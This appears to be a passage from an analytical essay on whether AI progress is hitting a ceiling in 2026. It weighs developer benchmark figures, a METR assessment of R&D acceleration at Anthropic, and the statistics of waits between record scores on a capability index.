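A known cause is the most useful evidence, but people can find a plausible one for almost any flat stretch. The limits of pre-training were a real cause in 2024, yet they did not hold back the next models. The opposite error is to rule out a ceiling because nobody has identified its cause. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks for such causes inside a company. METR found no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But METR changed its mind about possible obstacles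 several times and has little confidence in this conclusion. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

Harder tests can show that a plateau in scores comes from the test rather than from a slowdown in AI progress. Scores on the latest ones have not flattened. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the company's new model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, the score rose from 65.6% to 74.2%. In logits, these gains are 1.2 and 0.4. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that the score on FrontierSWE v2, a coding benchmark, rose from 56.3% to 69.9%. These are a developer's own figures for selected tests, so they are better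 evidence that scores can still rise than of how fast models are improving in general.

Harder benchmarks can also all fail to measure the same thing. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two at the top of its index. This result does not show a plateau, since earlier models may have done much worse. But usefulness at work could level off while the index keeps rising.

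The third row of the table compares results with inputs. If compute and research effort keep growing but results stop improving, a ceiling becomes more likely, but a flat stretch during one of the training pauses of 2026 would be little evidence about the limits of the technology. The comparison can fail if the relevant input is one that nobody outside the company can measure. METR had access to Anthropic's data on compute and found that progress had sped up. By Anthropic's version of the index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR is confident that faster growth in compute was not the reason.

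The last check, a return to the old level, is the hardest to apply to AI. Near a logistic ceiling, a gap shrinks in proportion to e^(−rt). With r = 0.5 a year, a quantity knocked 20 points below its ceiling is about 12 points below it after a year and 7 after two. A quantity that had only paused would have no particular level to return to. Hirooka's interrupted products, for example, resumed growing and passed the level at which a recession had stopped them. But AI models rarely lose abilities, and a running maximum hides any decline. Checking for the return, or for the alternating deviations that a delayed response produces, would require the scores of successive models from one developer, including the bad ones.

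### The November 2026 record

By 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 had held the record for 12 weeks. Only three of the 16 earlier waits between records had lasted that long. This is weak evidence of a plateau, because about 30% of waits would be longer than 12 weeks if records arrived independently of one another.

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, according to Globaia. Epoch AI's trend forecast for 12 November was 168.0, with a 90% range of 164.5 to 174.1, so the new record is near the top of that range. The score comes from a later edition of the index than the forecast, and a new edition can shift scores by a few points, but that is too little to reduce an 11.5-point gain to a stall. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that models are getting harder to measure.

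Forecasters now have the opposite problem of deciding whether growth has sped up or only jumped. METR estimates Anthropic's growth at about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 since. According to Globaia, adding other companies' models lowers the speed-up from 1.9 to 1.4 times, which could mean that Anthropic was partly catching up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump with the Mythos model and an otherwise unchanged pace, but he argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that many of METR's conclusions match his own.

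The next flat stretch would mean different things under the two explanations. If Fable 5.2 was a one-off jump and the trend is still 14 points a year, the trend will not reach 174 until about April 2027, so five months could pass without a new record even though growth had not slowed. If growth has doubled, a five-month wait would suggest that the faster pace had ended.
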